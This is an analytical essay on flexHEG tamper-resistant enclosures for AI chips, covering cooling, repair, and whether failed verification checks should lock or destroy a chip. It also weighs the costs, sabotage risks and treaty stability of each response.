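An enclosure has to keep tools out while letting heat escape, and Petrie and Aarne note that an Nvidia B200 chip can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat. The enclosure's wall could pass between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to be thin and conduct heat well.

The 2024 flexHEG report gives a simple calculation for a copper wall 2 centimetres thick:

temperature difference = power × thickness ÷ (area × thermal conductivity)

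An 820-square-millimetre chip producing 700 watts would be about 42 °C hotter than the outside of the wall. If the outside stayed at 20 °C, the chip would reach 62 °C, which seems manageable. At 1,200 watts over the same area, the difference would be 73 °C and the chip would reach 93 °C. A larger chip would spread the heat over more copper, but imperfect contact between the parts would make the chip hotter.

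Alternatively, the enclosure could contain the cooler as well. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. A radio sensor could detect changes to the foam. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a separate loop outside.

### Repairing enclosed chips

One large enclosure around a rack would be quicker to design than a separate one for every chip. But more parts would fail inside it, and an attacker who got through would reach many chips at once.

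The failure rate given in the previous section for large training jobs works out to about 0.29 failures per GPU a year. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have about 21 failures a year. If only one in ten required a new part, the rack would need about two repairs a year. If nobody could open the enclosure, eight or nine of its GPUs might stop working over four years.

Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators. This suits Nvidia's NVL72 rack, whose GPUs communicate through central switches. Using spares is harder in a grid like the one that connects Google's AI chips, where one failure can disrupt the paths between other chips.

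Technicians can repair a chip protected by a radio sensor, then close the case and record a new reference, whereas they can't open and reseal a conventional security mesh. But if the owner could record a new reference alone, they could tamper with the chip and then record the altered interior as normal. The system should accept a new reference only with the verifier's approval, perhaps after an inspection.

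### Existing chips and new designs

Some responses could protect chips that are already in use, while others have to be part of the original design.

| Response | Existing chips | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Log, report or all-clear signal | Firmware or an added monitoring device | Secure meter and signing key on the die |
| Counting the higher reading | The verifier can do it from two independent readings | Same |
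| Throttling or lock-out | Firmware with the manufacturer's help, though open to physical attack | Security blocks throughout the chip |
| Zeroization | An added enclosure can erase its own keys; stopping the chip needs changes to its firmware | A chip that can't start without the erased key |
| PUF in the enclosure | An added enclosure, with firmware that depends on its key | Same, with better-protected wiring |
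| Fuses or antifuses throughout the chip | Not possible | Part of the die |
| Capacitor discharge | Added circuits | Added or built-in circuits |
| Reactive layer | Difficult once the chip is packaged | Added during packaging |

New designs take a long time to reach most of the computing power in use. Petrie and Aarne guess that adding security hardware to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Thiergart and colleagues advise buyers to negotiate with manufacturers while a chip is still being designed, because nobody can add these features after the design has gone to the factory.

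Adding an enclosure later is quicker, but someone could divert the bare chips before they were enclosed. The 2024 flexHEG report suggests pairing each accelerator with a particular guarantee processor so that the accelerator can't work without it. The two would have to be paired before the chips left a trusted factory, and accelerators already on sale may not support pairing.

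## When a failed check should destroy the chip

Destruction is the only response that nobody can undo after a false alarm, so it needs the strongest justification. The argument for it is that some adversaries don't mind being discovered, so reports won't stop them. If the chip survives, they can study it, defeat its protections and use it again. On this view, a promise about how a chip will be used is credible only if breaking the promise means losing the chip permanently.

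Petrie and Aarne describe an adversary of this kind, a state that openly breaks a treaty and puts thousands of technical experts to work on its own chips. A log entry would not deter such a state, so the chip must act by itself. This doesn't show that the chip must destroy itself, because it could lock itself instead.

The risk of reuse is a better argument for destruction. The owner of a locked chip can keep attacking it for years and may lose only time when an attempt fails.

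The claim about promises goes too far, because a chip only has to stay unusable until the promise expires or the chip is no longer worth using. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the companion report on treaties, suggest that owners might make binding promises for a limited time. If a chip has four useful years left, a lock that takes five years to break works as well as destroying the chip. But nobody can show in advance that a lock would hold off a state for five years.

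### Past use and future use

Petrie and Aarne want chips permanently disabled only for promises about future use, and think tamper evidence is enough to verify past use. An owner who wants others to believe a record of past use loses their trust once an inspector finds the seal broken. But with a promise about future use, the inspector may not find the broken seal until after the owner has violated the promise.

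Their development plan follows this order, starting with a tamper-evident enclosure, which they estimate would take 2 to 10 person-years and probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. An enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state might become a separate project, perhaps run by governments with classified knowledge of hardware security. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, also treats as unsolved the problem of making either kind of protection affordable and available at scale for advanced AI chips.

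FlexHEG would disable a chip only after a breach of its enclosure, but failed checks also differ in urgency. If a reporting meter fails a check, the record of past work may be false, and the verifier can reject it. A failed check on a licence meter is more urgent because the limit on future work may have stopped working. Even then, the chip can lock itself before destruction is considered.

### Practising on sacrificed chips

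An attacker can open a hundred chips, lose them all, and use what they learn on ten thousand others. At $30,000 each, the hundred chips cost $3 million, or 1 per cent of the price of the ten thousand. Anyone planning a large secret training run needs a method that works on many chips, so they would have to practise anyway.

Destruction does make practice more expensive. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts to perfect a method can practice on a few chips if they lock after a failure and can be unlocked, but needs 1,000 chips, or $30 million, if each failure destroys one. Failures also cost money when the attacker moves on to the main fleet. The table shows the attacker's losses before successfully altering 10,000 chips, assuming that every failed attempt destroys a chip.

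| Success rate per chip | Chips destroyed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 | $300 million |
| 90% | 1,111 | $33 million |
| 99% | 101 | $3 million |
| 99.9% | 10 | $300,000 |

Destroying the chip is therefore a strong defence against unreliable tampering methods but a weak one against reliable methods. It works best if the attacker can't easily tell what went wrong. Petrie and Aarne suggest something similar for checks on network traffic, where a device that finds a discrepancy would slow down in a partly random way. An attacker then couldn't get a clear result from testing a "canary", a device they are willing to lose.

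It's hard to do the same with destruction. If the chip destroys itself as soon as a needle touches a particular wire, the attacker learns where that wire is. A random delay would hide this but give the attacker more time inside the enclosure.

The verifier can also make practice chips harder to obtain. Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats to tamper with a few chips it could plausibly report as lost. Aarne and Petrie propose that owners send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and that each device log when it was switched on and off so that inspectors could ask about the gaps. Both measures seem necessary. If one in ten of the failures discussed earlier ended with a discarded chip, the owner of 100,000 chips would discard about 2,900 a year and could easily hide a hundred practice chips among them.

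### Sabotage through false triggers

If a failed check could destroy a chip, anyone able to cause failed checks could destroy a rival's fleet. Losing 100,000 chips would cost the rival $3 billion. Having them suspended for two days would cost about $4 million, plus the cost of delayed work, if the chips' price is spread evenly over four years.

Keeping the destructive circuit off the network, as flexHEG does, blocks false remote commands but not sabotage built into the design. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in designing or making the hardware could add a backdoor that disables chips on a signal or a timer. A timer would work without a network connection. They also mention subtler sabotage that causes unpredictable errors, as in the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme.

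Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand, partly to check that the self-disablement mechanism responds to tampering. Technicians would also take detailed images of some of the sampled devices and compare them with the published design. If 1,000 devices in a production run had a backdoor, sampling at that rate would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Imaging matters most here, because a chip with a timer set to go off in three years would behave normally in every other test.

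They also suggest that two rival blocs could each build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want an enclosure that the other couldn't open. This makes sense if the enclosures only record tampering, but if they destroy the chips, each bloc would have a means of destroying its rival's fleet. Aarne and Petrie think denying the designers access to the finished chips would remove many concerns about backdoors, but it wouldn't remove the concern about timers.

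### Lost evidence

Inspectors can't run a test workload on a destroyed chip, and they may not be able to tell whether a fault or an attack triggered the response. If an inspection was due, a covert cheat could trigger the response on the chips they had altered and blame a false alarm.

Storing the evidence off the chip partly solves this problem. If the chip regularly sends signed readings and sensor data to the verifier, destroying the chip erases only the last few moments of the record. The owner could also be required to return every destroyed chip, so that triggering the response would lead to an inspection instead of preventing one.

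The method of destruction also affects how much evidence of tampering survives. Antifuses can disable a chip and leave most of its structure intact, so an inspector could still look for drilled holes or added wires. A layer of nanothermite might burn away this evidence. But an attacker can also examine whatever is left intact. Preserving the evidence seems better for a chip in a known data centre, but there is less reason to do so for a smuggled chip that no inspector will ever see.

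### Whether owners would buy such chips

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that owners would accept an extra cost for flexHEG of 1 to 2 per cent in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with high-level support. These figures imply limits on false alarms. One per cent of a $30,000 chip is $300, or $75 a year over four years. If false alarms were the only extra cost, they could destroy no more than one chip in 400 each year. The limit would be one in 80 at 5 per cent and one in 20 at 20 per cent.

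In the earlier example, an enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years. If each false alarm destroyed the chip, an honest owner would lose about a third of their chips within four years. Even the most willing buyers in Petrie and Aarne's guess would need enclosures twice as reliable, and ordinary buyers would need them about forty times as reliable. These limits don't include losses from interrupted training.

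A regulator or insurer could pay for chips destroyed by mistake. If that happened to one chip in 400 each year, replacing them in a fleet of 100,000 would cost $7.5 million a year. The insurer would still have to tell mistakes from failed attacks, which is another reason to preserve evidence. Otherwise, attackers could claim compensation for chips destroyed while they were practising.

Some owners might accept the risk in return for a benefit. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments confident about how chips were being used might have less need for export controls, which would give chip makers more customers. They add that governments might need to be extremely confident before removing existing controls. A more realistic benefit may be that governments don't extend the controls to more countries.

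IFP, an American think tank, proposes an enclosure that erases secrets and makes the chip non-functional when it detects tampering. The same hardware could protect a developer's model from theft, which gives the chip's owner a reason to want it. IFP compares secure metering to the odometer, which let sellers of used cars prove how far a car had travelled. The comparison explains demand for meters better than demand for self-destruction, because a jammed odometer doesn't disable the car. IFP doesn't expect companies to develop the technology without public support.

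### A rule for deciding

A verifier could compare the expected losses from acting and from not acting. Let *p* be the probability that someone has tampered with the chip, *H* the harm if a tampered chip stays in use, and *V* the value of the chip. The verifier should destroy the chip only if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *V*

The left side is the expected harm from leaving the chip running, and the right side is the expected loss from destroying an honest owner's chip. For a $30,000 chip and the 9 per cent probability calculated earlier for a single failed check, destruction is justified only if the harm exceeds about $300,000 per chip. That threshold falls to about $300 with the 99 per cent probability for two independent failed checks.

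The rule overstates the case for destruction because it assumes that the only alternative is to leave the chip running. The verifier could lock the chip instead. A tampered chip would then do harm only if the attacker defeated the lock. If the chance of that is *q*, the left side becomes *p* × *q* × *H*. The last column of this table assumes that attackers defeat one lock in a hundred and ignores the delay to honest owners.

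| Probability of tampering | Harm needed if the chip would keep running | Harm needed if the chip could be locked |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $303,000 | $30 million |
| 50% | $30,000 | $3 million |
| 99% | $303 | $30,000 |
| 99.9% | $30 | $3,000 |

The choice of *q* can matter as much as the quality of the check. A *q* of one in a hundred might be reasonable for a company that expects inspectors. For a state with years to work on the chip, *q* could be close to 1, and the middle column would apply again.

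The harm per chip also depends on how many chips have been tampered with. The chip in the earlier examples would need about three centuries to reach the EU threshold alone, so one tampered chip adds almost nothing to the risk from a large secret training run. About 320 such chips together could reach the threshold in a year. At $300,000 per chip, destroying all 320 on a 9 per cent suspicion makes sense only if preventing that run is worth at least about $96 million. At 99 per cent, preventing it only has to be worth about $96,000.

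A verifier who receives reports from the whole fleet could wait to respond until enough chips had failed their checks to matter. The circuit inside an enclosure can't do this, because its isolation from the network also stops it from receiving information about other chips. Model theft is different because, as Petrie and Aarne note, one compromised device might be enough.

Deterrence complicates the rule further. Suppose the threat of destruction cuts the share of chips with falsified meters from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. The probability that a single failed check means tampering then falls from 9 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, and the harm needed to justify destruction rises to about $30 million per chip. A verifier who applied the rule case by case would stop destroying chips, and owners would eventually notice that the verifier no longer carried out the threat.

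To keep the threat credible, the verifier would have to commit in advance to destroying chips that probably haven't been tampered with. That is hard to defend when the only evidence is that two meters disagree. Better evidence would reduce the problem, and so would a penalty that a court could reverse.

### Regulators, exporters and treaty partners

A domestic regulator has the least need to destroy chips. Petrie and Aarne treat companies under domestic law as covert adversaries, who would have to limit a scheme to a few trusted employees because any of them might report it. They cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which dozens of employees helped the company cheat on emissions tests. A regulator can inspect the chips, fine the company and prosecute its managers. Locking a suspect chip during the investigation and any prosecution should normally be enough, and destroying it would mainly remove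 evidence.

Export licences provide a better case for destroying the chip, because the regulator may have no power over whoever ends up with it. Aarne and Petrie note that a system could do without a register of who owns each chip only if every chip were perfectly tamper-proof and disabled itself irreparably, and if the rules blocked every violation without any threat of punishment. They think this is very unlikely when governments first rely on the technology.

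A smuggled chip will stop working when its licence expires, so destroying it adds protection only if the smuggler tries to get around the licence. A breach of the enclosure is good evidence of such an attempt. A failed consistency check is weaker evidence. Locking the chip in response does the exporter little harm, since a legitimate buyer can apply for a new licence.

The argument for destruction looks strongest in a treaty between rivals, because an attacker there may be able to defeat almost any lock. But destruction can also make a treaty less stable. Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only verify what states have done, and the other parties retaliate against a violation. In the other, the chips themselves enforce shared rules. They think the first kind would probably be more stable, because when one side cheats, the other can immediately stop complying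 too.

They use a simple model of two states to show why this matters. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race is worth more, say 1.5. Suppose losing is worth nothing, the first state to defect has a 75 per cent chance of winning, and the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe worth nothing to either side. Defecting is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, so a state has a slight reason to defect. If a quick response from the other side cuts the chance of winning to 55 per cent, defecting is worth about 0.74, and keeping the agreement is clearly better.

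Rules enforced by the chips slow this response down. A state that had secretly learnt to defeat the enclosures could free its own chips from the rules, while its honest rival would still have to learn how. If the enclosures destroyed any chip that someone opened, the honest state would lose many of its chips while learning, so it would be harmed more than the cheat.

Aarne and Petrie allow an exception for cases where breaking the rules for a short time could do catastrophic damage or give one state a decisive lead. Retaliation would then come too late, so the chips would have to prevent the violation themselves. They argue that with nearly real-time verification, the damage or decisive lead might have to come within hours, which they didn't find particularly plausible in 2025. A treaty that relies on destructive enclosures should probably include a lawful way out, such as restrictions that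 end a few months after a state gives notice. That would give the other parties time to react without trapping honest states.

### Who should control the trigger

In the talk *flexHEG*, David "Davidad" Dalrymple sets out requirements for the design that are meant to protect both governments and chip owners. He co-wrote the flexHEG overview with Petrie and colleagues, so his criteria are not an independent endorsement of it. He wants governments to be able to prevent certain computations even if the owner has secret help from another state. A chip under physical attack should "fail bricked", so that nobody can use it or recover its data. But the owner must also be able to trust that the hardware will restrict the chip only under disclosed policies, with no secret way to shut it down.

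These requirements are compatible if nobody can order destruction and the parties decide together only when a chip should slow down or lock. Davidad would let them update such policies as often as every ten minutes to respond to emergencies. That speed would be dangerous if an update could also destroy chips, because someone who stole a set of keys could destroy a fleet before anyone noticed.

He also wants updates to be able to permanently rule out certain future policies. A good use of this would be to rule out ever adding a remote destruction command.

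Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor accept new rules only with valid signatures from at least *k* different parties on a list of *n*. Important changes can require more signatures than minor ones. If each of five parties has an independent 1 per cent chance of having its key stolen in a given year, the chance that at least three keys are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000.

Even without a theft, three of the five could agree to act against one of the others. In Aarne and Petrie's example, a majority passes a rule that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one state. They therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. But if chips lock when their current rules expire, a state with a veto can threaten to lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign anything. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the existing rules, so that it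 could keep the chips running without being able to impose new rules.

Publishing the rules for a failed check would help a cheater stay within them, but Aarne and Petrie favour openness for the international system that oversees production, because the main attackers are the participating states, which would know how it worked anyway. Publication would mostly help independent researchers, who could attack randomly selected devices and earn rewards for finding flaws.

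Another reason to make the rules for responses public is that an owner can't check that there is no secret lever if the conditions for locking or destroying the chip are secret. The verifier can still keep the timing of random tests unpredictable. Davidad also accepts some confidential material in policies, such as data used to evaluate AI models, but a secret tolerance would be hard to distinguish from a secret lever.

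### A graduated policy

The response to a failed check could depend on the evidence. No source proposes exactly this policy, but it combines responses already in the designs.

| Evidence | Response | How an honest owner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| One failed check | Log and report it, and count the higher reading | The verifier corrects the record |
| Repeated failures under different workloads, or two independent checks failing | Lock the chip | It passes a test workload or an inspection and gets a new licence |
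| An alarm from one enclosure sensor | Lock the chip and erase its signing key | The manufacturer inspects it, reseals it and registers a new key |
| Alarms from several enclosure sensors, on a chip that has to enforce a promise about future use | Permanently disable the chip | The owner receives a replacement or compensation |

Under this policy, a failed consistency check alone never destroys a chip. A domestic regulator could leave out the last row, while an exporter might keep it. Treaty partners would have to decide whether they fear an overt attack more than being trapped by their own enclosures.

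A chip could also fall back to limited use instead of locking completely. Aarne and Petrie describe a baseline that would always allow any computation in a small enough cluster with little network bandwidth. An honest owner could keep running small jobs during an investigation, and a saboteur would gain less from setting off alarms. They think this baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions. Petrie and Aarne add that if it had a security flaw, nobody could fix the flaw without the owner's cooperation.

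A graduated policy gives an attacker more steps to exploit. An attacker could keep every discrepancy small enough to cause only log entries. One who got past all but one of the enclosure's sensors would face a lock instead of destruction, and could keep working on the chip. A rival could also lock a fleet at a critical moment without destroying anything, and losing two days during a crisis might do more than $4 million of harm. A verifier may also hesitate to lock the chips of a powerful company or state, so the lower steps probably need to be automatic.

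The policy also makes no use of some of the best evidence of tampering, a failed check and an enclosure alarm in the same hour, because flexHEG keeps the two circuits separate. A designer could connect them so that destruction required both signals. A remote attacker who faked a failed check would then still have to breach the enclosure to destroy the chip. But an attacker who controlled the guarantee processor could suppress the failed check, then open the enclosure without destroying the chip.
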